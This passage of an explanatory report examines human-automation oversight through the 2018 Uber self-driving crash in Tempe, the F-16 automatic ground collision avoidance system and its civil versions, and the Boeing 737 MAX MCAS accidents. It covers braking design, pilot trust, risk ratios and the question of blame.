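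Uber had also deliberately limited the software's response to emergencies. It defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system did not brake for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over then, but the system gave no alert when that second began.

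After that second, the system used its maximum permitted braking only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was legitimate, but Uber reduced needless interventions by removing much of the car's ability to respond to real hazards, assuming that the person in the seat would respond when the car did not.

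A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that Uber's braking limits mattered more than the one-second pause, which has attracted much of the attention. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the car had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the braking could build up only gradually. Police determined that the car could brake on that road at 92% of the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at perhaps 15 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes responded.

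Recognising the pedestrian earlier would have made the biggest difference. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard.

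### The automatic brake that Uber switched off

The car came with City Safety, Volvo's own system for preventing such collisions. It warns a driver who is about to hit something and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Of the three patterns, this is machine monitoring. City Safety was active when a person drove the test car, but it switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

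Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Under average conditions, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not react, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, usually because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

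These results come from the manufacturer and are based on a model in which the sensors worked perfectly. The car would also have been travelling at about 43 or 44 mph when the brake engaged, which is at or just above the pedestrian function's 43 mph limit. However, a physical test gave similar results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have prevented the death, although 17 in 20 shouldn't be taken as the probability.

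Uber had replaced the driver with experimental software and disabled the car's built-in collision-avoidance system, which could have monitored that software. The NTSB concluded that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system should have priority, so both could run together. The conflict between the systems was a real engineering problem, but the companies solved it within nine months of the crash.

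Uber had also removed a human check. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. Safety was never the main reason for having the second employee, but another person in the car can spot a hazard and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television at the wheel.

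A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken Uber's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

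Research on this problem began with the military during the Second World War, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened at irregular intervals about a dozen times every half hour. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter later on, a drop in performance that psychologists call a vigilance decline.

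Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's work to factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. She concluded that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. That is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his volunteers still caught most of the signals after two hours, but it is a fair judgment about a job in which one miss can kill someone.

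Bainbridge's larger argument is that automation gives people a harder job than the one it takes away. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something unusual happens. Skill fades without practice, so someone who has monitored a process for months may handle it like a beginner. Operators also need time to work out what a process is doing. She noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, while someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

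When the machine is faster or more accurate than its supervisor, the person also can't check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Trying to force people to pay attention doesn't necessarily work. Bainbridge observed that operators told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She suggested alarms for rare events, regular practice at manual control, and simulators where hands-on practice isn't practical. But she thought failures that unfold within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. Uber's design did nearly the opposite, since its software suppressed its own response 1.2 seconds before impact and left a person to handle the emergency.

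The vigilance decline is a poor explanation of what Vasquez did. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, about 15 minutes into the drive on public roads. By Bainbridge's half-hour rule, she should still have been able to pay attention. A city street also offers much more to look at than a blank dial.

Automation complacency fits better, because it depends on experience with a machine and can be present from the first minute of a shift. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the main review of the evidence, found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

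In a well-known experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers also had to notice any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all of them.

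The last result complicates applying the research to Tempe, because it suggests that people can supervise a machine fairly well over short periods if nothing competes for their attention. Uber's operators did have a competing task, recording events on the tablet, but Vasquez wasn't using the tablet before the crash. A television programme on her own phone was competing for her attention. The research helps explain why looking away came to feel safe, but it doesn't show that she was unable to watch the road.

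The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, about 800 miles in all, which was enough to make it feel safe. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg cited those trips as the reason someone might behave as she did. He saw the same complacency in the company, which dropped the second employee because testing was going so well. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are more likely to miss failures in systems that seldom fail.

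About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took manual control three seconds later. This routine handover does not show how quickly she would have reacted in an emergency, but an alert when the software first detected an object in the road might have given her enough time. The alarm she received came a fifth of a second before impact.

When Uber resumed testing, it again put two people in each car and limited anyone's time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also fitted a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. This was closer to a hybrid design, in which a person supervised the car, a camera monitored the person, and Volvo's brake could act if both missed something. Uber also dropped the one-second pause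 and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where needless braking is less likely to cause harm.

### Responsibility for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to the company's poor safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

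Prosecutors handled the criminal case separately, and the NTSB's findings do not determine legal liability. Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County, decided whether to charge Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, Polk (2019) wrote that her office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with the company. She found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019). Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

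The same letter recommended that Tempe police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide, which carries a minimum of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*).

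Before the case ended, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

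Elish's clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish pointed out that within days of the Uber crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. She questioned whether it was reasonable to give anyone the job of taking over at the last moment, given how badly people do it.

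The opposing case is that Vasquez had a great deal of control and neglected to use it. She could have disengaged the system at any time by touching the brake. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and had forbidden her to use a phone. Her account was streaming a television programme for the whole 39 minutes on public roads. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes.

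Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been looking at the tablet, but the records contradicted both statements. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the tablet or the phone.

Vasquez also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The NTSB found that the street was much better lit than it looks in the car's dark video, which seems to support her account. In a test a few nights later, a police officer driving the same car very slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez had accurate information in front of her and a working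 brake.

Elish's argument therefore applies well to the last second, when no one in that seat could have done much, and less well to the 39 minutes before it. It is hard to argue that Vasquez's plea put blame on someone who did nothing wrong, but her negligence doesn't excuse the people who designed her job. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, so it knew that the rule alone didn't keep their eyes on the road. It still relied on one unsupervised person to catch whatever the software missed, and no one at the company faced criminal charges for that decision.

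## Fighter jets that pull up by themselves: the automatic ground collision avoidance system

In Uber's test car, a person was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, is a form of machine monitoring that reverses those roles. A pilot flies the aircraft, and if it is about to hit the ground, the software takes control for a few seconds and then returns it to the pilot. US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the system since 2014.

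Auto GCAS is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots do this when they are disoriented, fixated on a target or overloaded with tasks, or when they black out in a hard turn. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, who might be unconscious or too disoriented to respond correctly. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a case study by Niedober, Ho and colleagues written shortly before Auto GCAS entered service, describes a US defence review of 2005–06. The review found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though the military had added numerous ground-warning systems.

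### How the system recovers an aircraft

The software repeats a short cycle throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system and places the aircraft on a digital map of ground heights.
2. It projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It draws a profile of the nearby ground from the map and allows a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the projection.
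4. It compares the path with the profile. If the recovery would still clear the ground, it does nothing and starts the cycle again.
5. When the projected path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, which makes everything on board feel five times its normal weight. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

Because the software projects the path of an escape maneuver, a steep dive alone doesn't trigger a recovery. A pilot diving at a target may spend several seconds on course to hit the ground, and the system doesn't intervene while a pull-up would still work.

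The system also doesn't observe the pilot, so it can't mistake a squint for sleep, as a camera in a car might. The drawback is that it can't tell an unconscious pilot from one who is about to pull up.

The pilot can override a recovery, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots can also switch the system off in flight. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so an alert pilot can act before the system does.

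### Three requirements in order of priority

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the mission, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but the other two requirements take priority whenever they conflict with it.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes work on open-source versions, gives an example of "do no harm" outranking the chance of a rescue. The software disables itself if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is. This leaves the pilot unprotected, but a recovery based on a false reading could fly a safe aircraft into the ground, much as a faulty sensor led to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

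The second requirement applies when the sensors are working but the danger isn't yet certain. Auto GCAS waits in this situation, whereas a system built only to prevent collisions would pull up early to be safe. According to the project, pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. Needless pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot. Ranking protection last among the requirements may therefore save more lives over the years than ranking it first.

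### Why it acts so late

To find out how long the system should wait, the developers ran flight tests in 1997, with Sweden as a partner. Pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier work had defined a needless intervention by height above the ground, but these tests used time. The results fitted well with a single rule, which was that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still miss the ground.

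In a simplified example, a fighter dives at 30 degrees with its wings level, at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If it could reach 5 g instantly, it would need about 135 metres to level out. The 1.5 seconds in which the system may act therefore cover only 150 metres of height, from about 285 metres above the ground down to about 135.

A warning can't meet the same standard. Niedober and colleagues cite evidence that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery. In the example, the alarm would have to sound at 335 metres, half a second before pilots would consider an intervention necessary. They conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning system and that the recovery has to be automatic.

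The pull-up also has to be hard so that it can start later. At 2 g, the same dive would take about 510 metres to level out, so the system would have to take over while a pilot could still pull out at 5 g with plenty of height to spare.

This design leaves little margin for error. Errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery must together fit within the 1.5 seconds, or 150 metres in the example. If they add up to more, the aircraft may hit the ground during the recovery. In terms of the general risk formula, the designers accepted a few more missed errors in exchange for far fewer needless interventions. The loss of protection appears small, since the engineers' tests indicated that the system would prevent 98% of collisions.

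### The record since 2014

Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) summary *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* both attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flight into terrain. If the system prevented 98% of those crashes and pilots died from other causes at the same rate, it would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin attributes 26% of aircraft losses to flight into terrain, but an AFRL article on a congressional commission's findings attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions.

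The number of confirmed rescues has risen. Thuloweit reported in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system had saved four pilots by August 2016. AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a rescue in July 2020, and its undated summary lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin gives the highest published total, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals seem to differ because they were made at different times. Lockheed Martin's page is also undated, so the true figure may now be higher.

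The best-known rescue happened over the American Southwest on 5 May 2016. A trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising combat manoeuvres with an instructor in a second F-16. He rolled, pulled hard and blacked out without the tunnel vision that usually warned him. The next thing he remembered was the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeating "recover" over the radio. After about a second of confusion, Ocho saw the ground rushing towards him and pulled up. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the jet upright, and his pull added to the recovery.

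Ocho did wake up, but he is unlikely to have saved himself without the system. It is designed to begin a recovery only within about a second and a half of the point of no return, and he spent most of that time working out where he was. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an alert pilot who was already about to pull up, so someone has to review each case before counting it as a rescue.

In 2001, the test pilot Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their jet, which did not have Auto GCAS, flew into the ground. The system can't prevent every kind of crash. It does not cover mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and a combined system for both dangers still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft when AFRL described it. An automatic pull-up also can't repair a damaged aircraft. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*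 (Cohen, 2024) described a loss that followed a partial power failure, and *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reported radio traffic that suggested a bird strike.

The FAA VAIL Project goes further and says the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the eight years after it received the system. That can't be true of every F-16 unless the terms are narrowed. In April 2018 Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, blacked out during a practice flight in Nevada and died when his F-16 hit the ground. The project's page omits the crash, which counts against Auto GCAS only if the jet had a working system that was switched on. Even so, a dozen rescues are strong evidence that the system works, especially since years of added warnings had not changed the crash rate.

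The F-35 received the system in 2019, and its programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life. The US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s.

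### Whether pilots trust it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its benefit depends on whether they are willing to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most that the system rarely acted when nothing was wrong. They also valued its reliability in tests, the warning marks on the display, and a pull-up much like the one they would have flown themselves.

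Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the engineers related questions. The highest level of automation that 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots would accept for this task was level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, at which the computer acts and then tells the person. The pilots' answer is notable because fighter pilots have a reputation for disliking any loss of control. But both groups had spent a long time with the system, and the researchers warned that pilots new to it might be less accepting.

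A later online survey of 142 operational Air Force pilots linked their trust in the system to human factors, what they had learned about it and their circumstances. Only about 12%, or roughly 17 pilots, had experienced an activation, so most had formed their opinion without one. The highest count of pilots rescued across the whole fleet is 13, so at least about four of the 17 must have had an activation that was not a confirmed rescue, although some of those activations may have been deliberate demonstrations.

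Nhut Ho and colleagues began a multi-year field study with F-16 squadrons and published its first-year results in 2017. The pilots they interviewed generally trusted the system, and news of lives saved strengthened that trust. Pilots also said that an activation did not damage their reputation, which the researchers hadn't expected. This finding matters because a pilot who feared embarrassment would have a reason to switch the system off.

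Too much trust would also be a problem. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed the system would always save them, and might use the display marks to judge how close to the ground they could go. The field study also found that the marks could change how pilots fly. If they do, pilots could make more of the dangerous errors that the system has to catch. Interviews and surveys can reveal this possibility, but measuring it would require comparing how low and how steeply pilots flew before and after they received the system.

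### A version for small civil aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded research on a version of the system for small private aircraft, which have a far worse safety record than airliners. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such a system could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in these aircraft and about 110 deaths a year. Ordinary autopilots don't remove the danger of flying into terrain and may add to it. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports an aviation safety committee's warning that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes of this kind.

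A light aircraft needs a different recovery from the F-16's because it climbs poorly. It is slow enough to turn tightly, so the software projects three escapes: straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so the recovery has to start earlier. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) judged from limited flight tests that an activation with 4 to 10 seconds of reaction time left would be acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot.

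Hook and colleagues measured how well NASA's version protects an aircraft and how often it intervenes needlessly. To test protection, they simulated more than 60,000 emergencies in a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, with randomly chosen speeds, dive angles, winds and terrain. The system prevented a crash in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures occurred when the aircraft was flying close to its minimum speed in very mountainous country.

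To test for needless interventions, the researchers fed the software position signals broadcast during more than 8,000 real flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. The software would have intervened needlessly at least once in 34.05% of the flights. The great majority of these cases were near airports, where pilots descend towards the ground on purpose. Many involved training, such as practising emergency landings or touching down and taking off again.

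Some of that figure comes from the method. The broadcasts don't include details such as the angle of bank, which the researchers had to estimate, and faulty height data caused some false activations. But the problem still seems real, because most recoveries in the simulations began while the aircraft was comfortably clear of the ground. This version protects about as well as the military one is supposed to, but it does so by acting early.

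LeClair and colleagues got better results in flight with a different version of the NASA software that Hook and colleagues tested. Their experimental installation made few needless interventions in 53 flights and avoided the ground when they recreated real accidents, but they also found critical deficiencies in the software. The flights totaled only 61.3 hours, which is too short to establish how often rare events happen. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the true rate of such events could have been as high as one every 20 hours.

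### The risk ratio

To decide whether such a system is safe enough to certify, LeClair and colleagues borrow a measure from the equipment that keeps airliners from hitting each other. The risk ratio is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Zero would mean that no collisions remained, one would mean that the system made no difference, and anything above one would mean that it made flying more dangerous. (One sentence in their report states the division the wrong way round, but the formula beside it is correct.)

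Three kinds of ground collision can still happen with the system: those it isn't designed to prevent, such as those that happen while it is inactive because the landing gear is down; those it tries and fails to prevent; and those it causes. In an invented example, 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. If 20 of those crashes are outside its scope, it fails to prevent 2 of the other 80, and it causes 3 new ones, the ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is (20 + 2 + 3) ÷ 100, or 0.25.

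Needless interventions don't appear in the formula, but they can still raise the ratio by annoying pilots into switching the system off. If half the pilots did so, their aircraft would have 50 crashes, while the protected half would have 12.5. The ratio would rise to 0.625, even though the software was no worse. This is why the second requirement outranks the third.

LeClair and colleagues propose limits for each kind of failure:

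| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Needless intervention in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Needless intervention in continuous low flight among mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Failure to avoid the ground | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Malfunction that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Malfunction that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

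The Van Nuys flights totalled a little over 3,000 hours, so NASA's version would have intervened needlessly almost once an hour. That rate is about nine times the most lenient limit in the table, although the proposal has no separate limit for needless interventions near airports.

The limits also quantify the ranking. En route, they allow the system to fail to save an aircraft 100 times as often as it endangers one. LeClair and colleagues argue that a failed rescue leaves the pilot in a danger that already existed, so the system only has to do better than an average pilot would with the same few seconds left. That standard doesn't apply to malfunctions that create a danger. They want large-scale simulation to look for these malfunctions, because flight tests alone are unlikely to reveal them.

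Two further safeguards limit the harm from a malfunction. The autopilot limits how sharply it will manoeuvre, whatever the collision software commands, and the pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately. On a clear day, the pilot can look out and see that a pull-up is a mistake because there is no hill ahead. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments while the aircraft is already climbing or turning. If the pilot wrongly decides that the pull-up is a mistake, disconnecting the system puts the aircraft back on course for the ground.

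## An automatic correction the pilots could not stop in time: the Boeing 737 MAX

Like Auto GCAS, software in the Boeing 737 MAX could step in while a pilot was flying by hand. But a single false reading could trigger it, and it could step in again each time the pilot corrected it. The software played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit farmland south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 on board.

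The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), counts as machine monitoring only in the broad sense that it intervened in human control. It measured the aircraft's state, not the pilot's, and kept pushing the nose down even if the pilot was pulling it up.

### Why Boeing added it

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, explains how they changed the handling. A wing stalls and loses lift if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, gets too high. At high angles, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further, so the control column would have become lighter as the plane approached a stall, which certification rules don't allow. Boeing also wanted the MAX to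 handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added MCAS. When the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed, the software turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots use the same surface for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the column.

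MCAS turned the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so its largest correction, 2.5 degrees, took a little over nine seconds. The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its neutral position. With the flaps up, the pilots' trim switches turn the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so the pilots needed more time to undo a correction than MCAS took to make it.

The pilots had three ways to resist. They could pull on the column, which moves the elevators (hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer), or reverse the correction with the trim switches on the control wheel. They could also flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor and leave only a hand-turned wheel for trimming. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the motor from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down even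 when a pilot was pulling it up.

### Lion Air 610

The left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air jet was a replacement that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The night before the crash, it nearly caused an accident on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued until landing. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. After 12 activations of the automatic nose-down trim over 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He later switched the motor back on, but the nose-down trimming returned almost immediately, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. He reported faulty airspeed and altitude readings afterwards, but not the stick shaker or his use of the switches, so the next crew did not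 know what had worked.

That crew took off the next morning with the stick shaker going and the two pilots' instruments showing different speeds and altitudes. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive for a couple of minutes, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

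The captain kept control through most of the activations by trimming back after each one. Meanwhile, the first officer searched the handbook for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and read it out. About a minute before the end of the flight, the captain asked him to take over but did not describe the repeated trimming. KNKT's timeline shows that the first officer's corrections were shorter. The cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position in one-degree units, with 4 as neutral and 0 as fully nose-down.

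| Seconds before the recording ended | Event | Stabilizer position afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | MCAS trims nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
| 46 | First officer trims nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | Not given |
| 39 | MCAS trims for about 3 seconds, until he trims back for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 35 | First officer trims nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
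| 27 | MCAS trims nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 18 | First officer trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | Not given |
| 11 | MCAS trims nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 8 | First officer trims nose-up for 2 seconds | Not given | Not given |
| 1 | MCAS activates again | Not given | Not given |

Before that last activation, MCAS had trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer had trimmed nose-up for about ten. He eventually pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force. Certification rules allow a design to require at most 75 pounds of force from a pilot, and only briefly.

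Each time he used the trim switches, he also reset MCAS, which he couldn't have known. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after he let go, MCAS activated again. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who trimmed would go all the way back to a balanced position. A short correction left the aircraft partly out of trim and allowed MCAS to push the nose down by the full amount again. If he had only pulled on the column, MCAS would not have reset.

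### Ethiopian 302

Four months later, the Ethiopian crew found the right switches quickly but still crashed. EAIB (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, says that just after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report had left out the evidence for this.

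MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. In nine seconds, it moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, and the captain was pulling on the control column with about 90 pounds of force. He briefly trimmed the stabilizer back to 2.3. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and he countered it with nine seconds of trim, which only returned the stabilizer to 2.3. The first officer then suggested the cutout switches. The crew apparently used them about 38 seconds after the first activation, and the next MCAS command had no effect.

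The stabilizer was now stuck well short of its starting position. The pilots had to keep pulling with 80 to 110 pounds of force, and the nose dropped whenever only one of them pulled. The first officer tried the hand-turned trim wheel and said it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. At such speeds, air loads on the tail make the wheel very hard to turn.

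About two and a half minutes after switching the motor off, the crew switched it back on. They made two very short trim inputs and tried to engage the autopilot. MCAS activated again and moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The recording ended 23 seconds later with the aircraft diving at more than 40 degrees.

Ethiopian and US investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed to the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the start of the Ethiopian finding of probable cause, which names repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. According to the aviation news service AIN (2022), the NTSB wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage engine power. It also wanted the report to cite the airline's failure to prepare its pilots, since Boeing and the FAA had sent out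 instructions after the Lion Air crash.

The NTSB's criticism of the crew is reasonable. In its emergency directive of November 2018, the FAA told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight and noted that they could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before turning them off. Reducing power would also have made the aircraft easier to control. Still, this crew had heard of the problem and picked the correct switches in well under a minute, during a climb with a stall warning shaking the column. A safety case should not depend on pilots doing better than that.

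### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing's safety analysis classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, based on FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within three seconds, trim away the extra force, and use the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued.

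The Lion Air pilots did react within about three seconds, but they pulled on the column, as pilots do when the nose drops. On the accident flight, nobody used the cutout switches, and the captain first used the trim switches after the ten-second activation had finished. At the next activation, he took eight seconds to use the trim switches.

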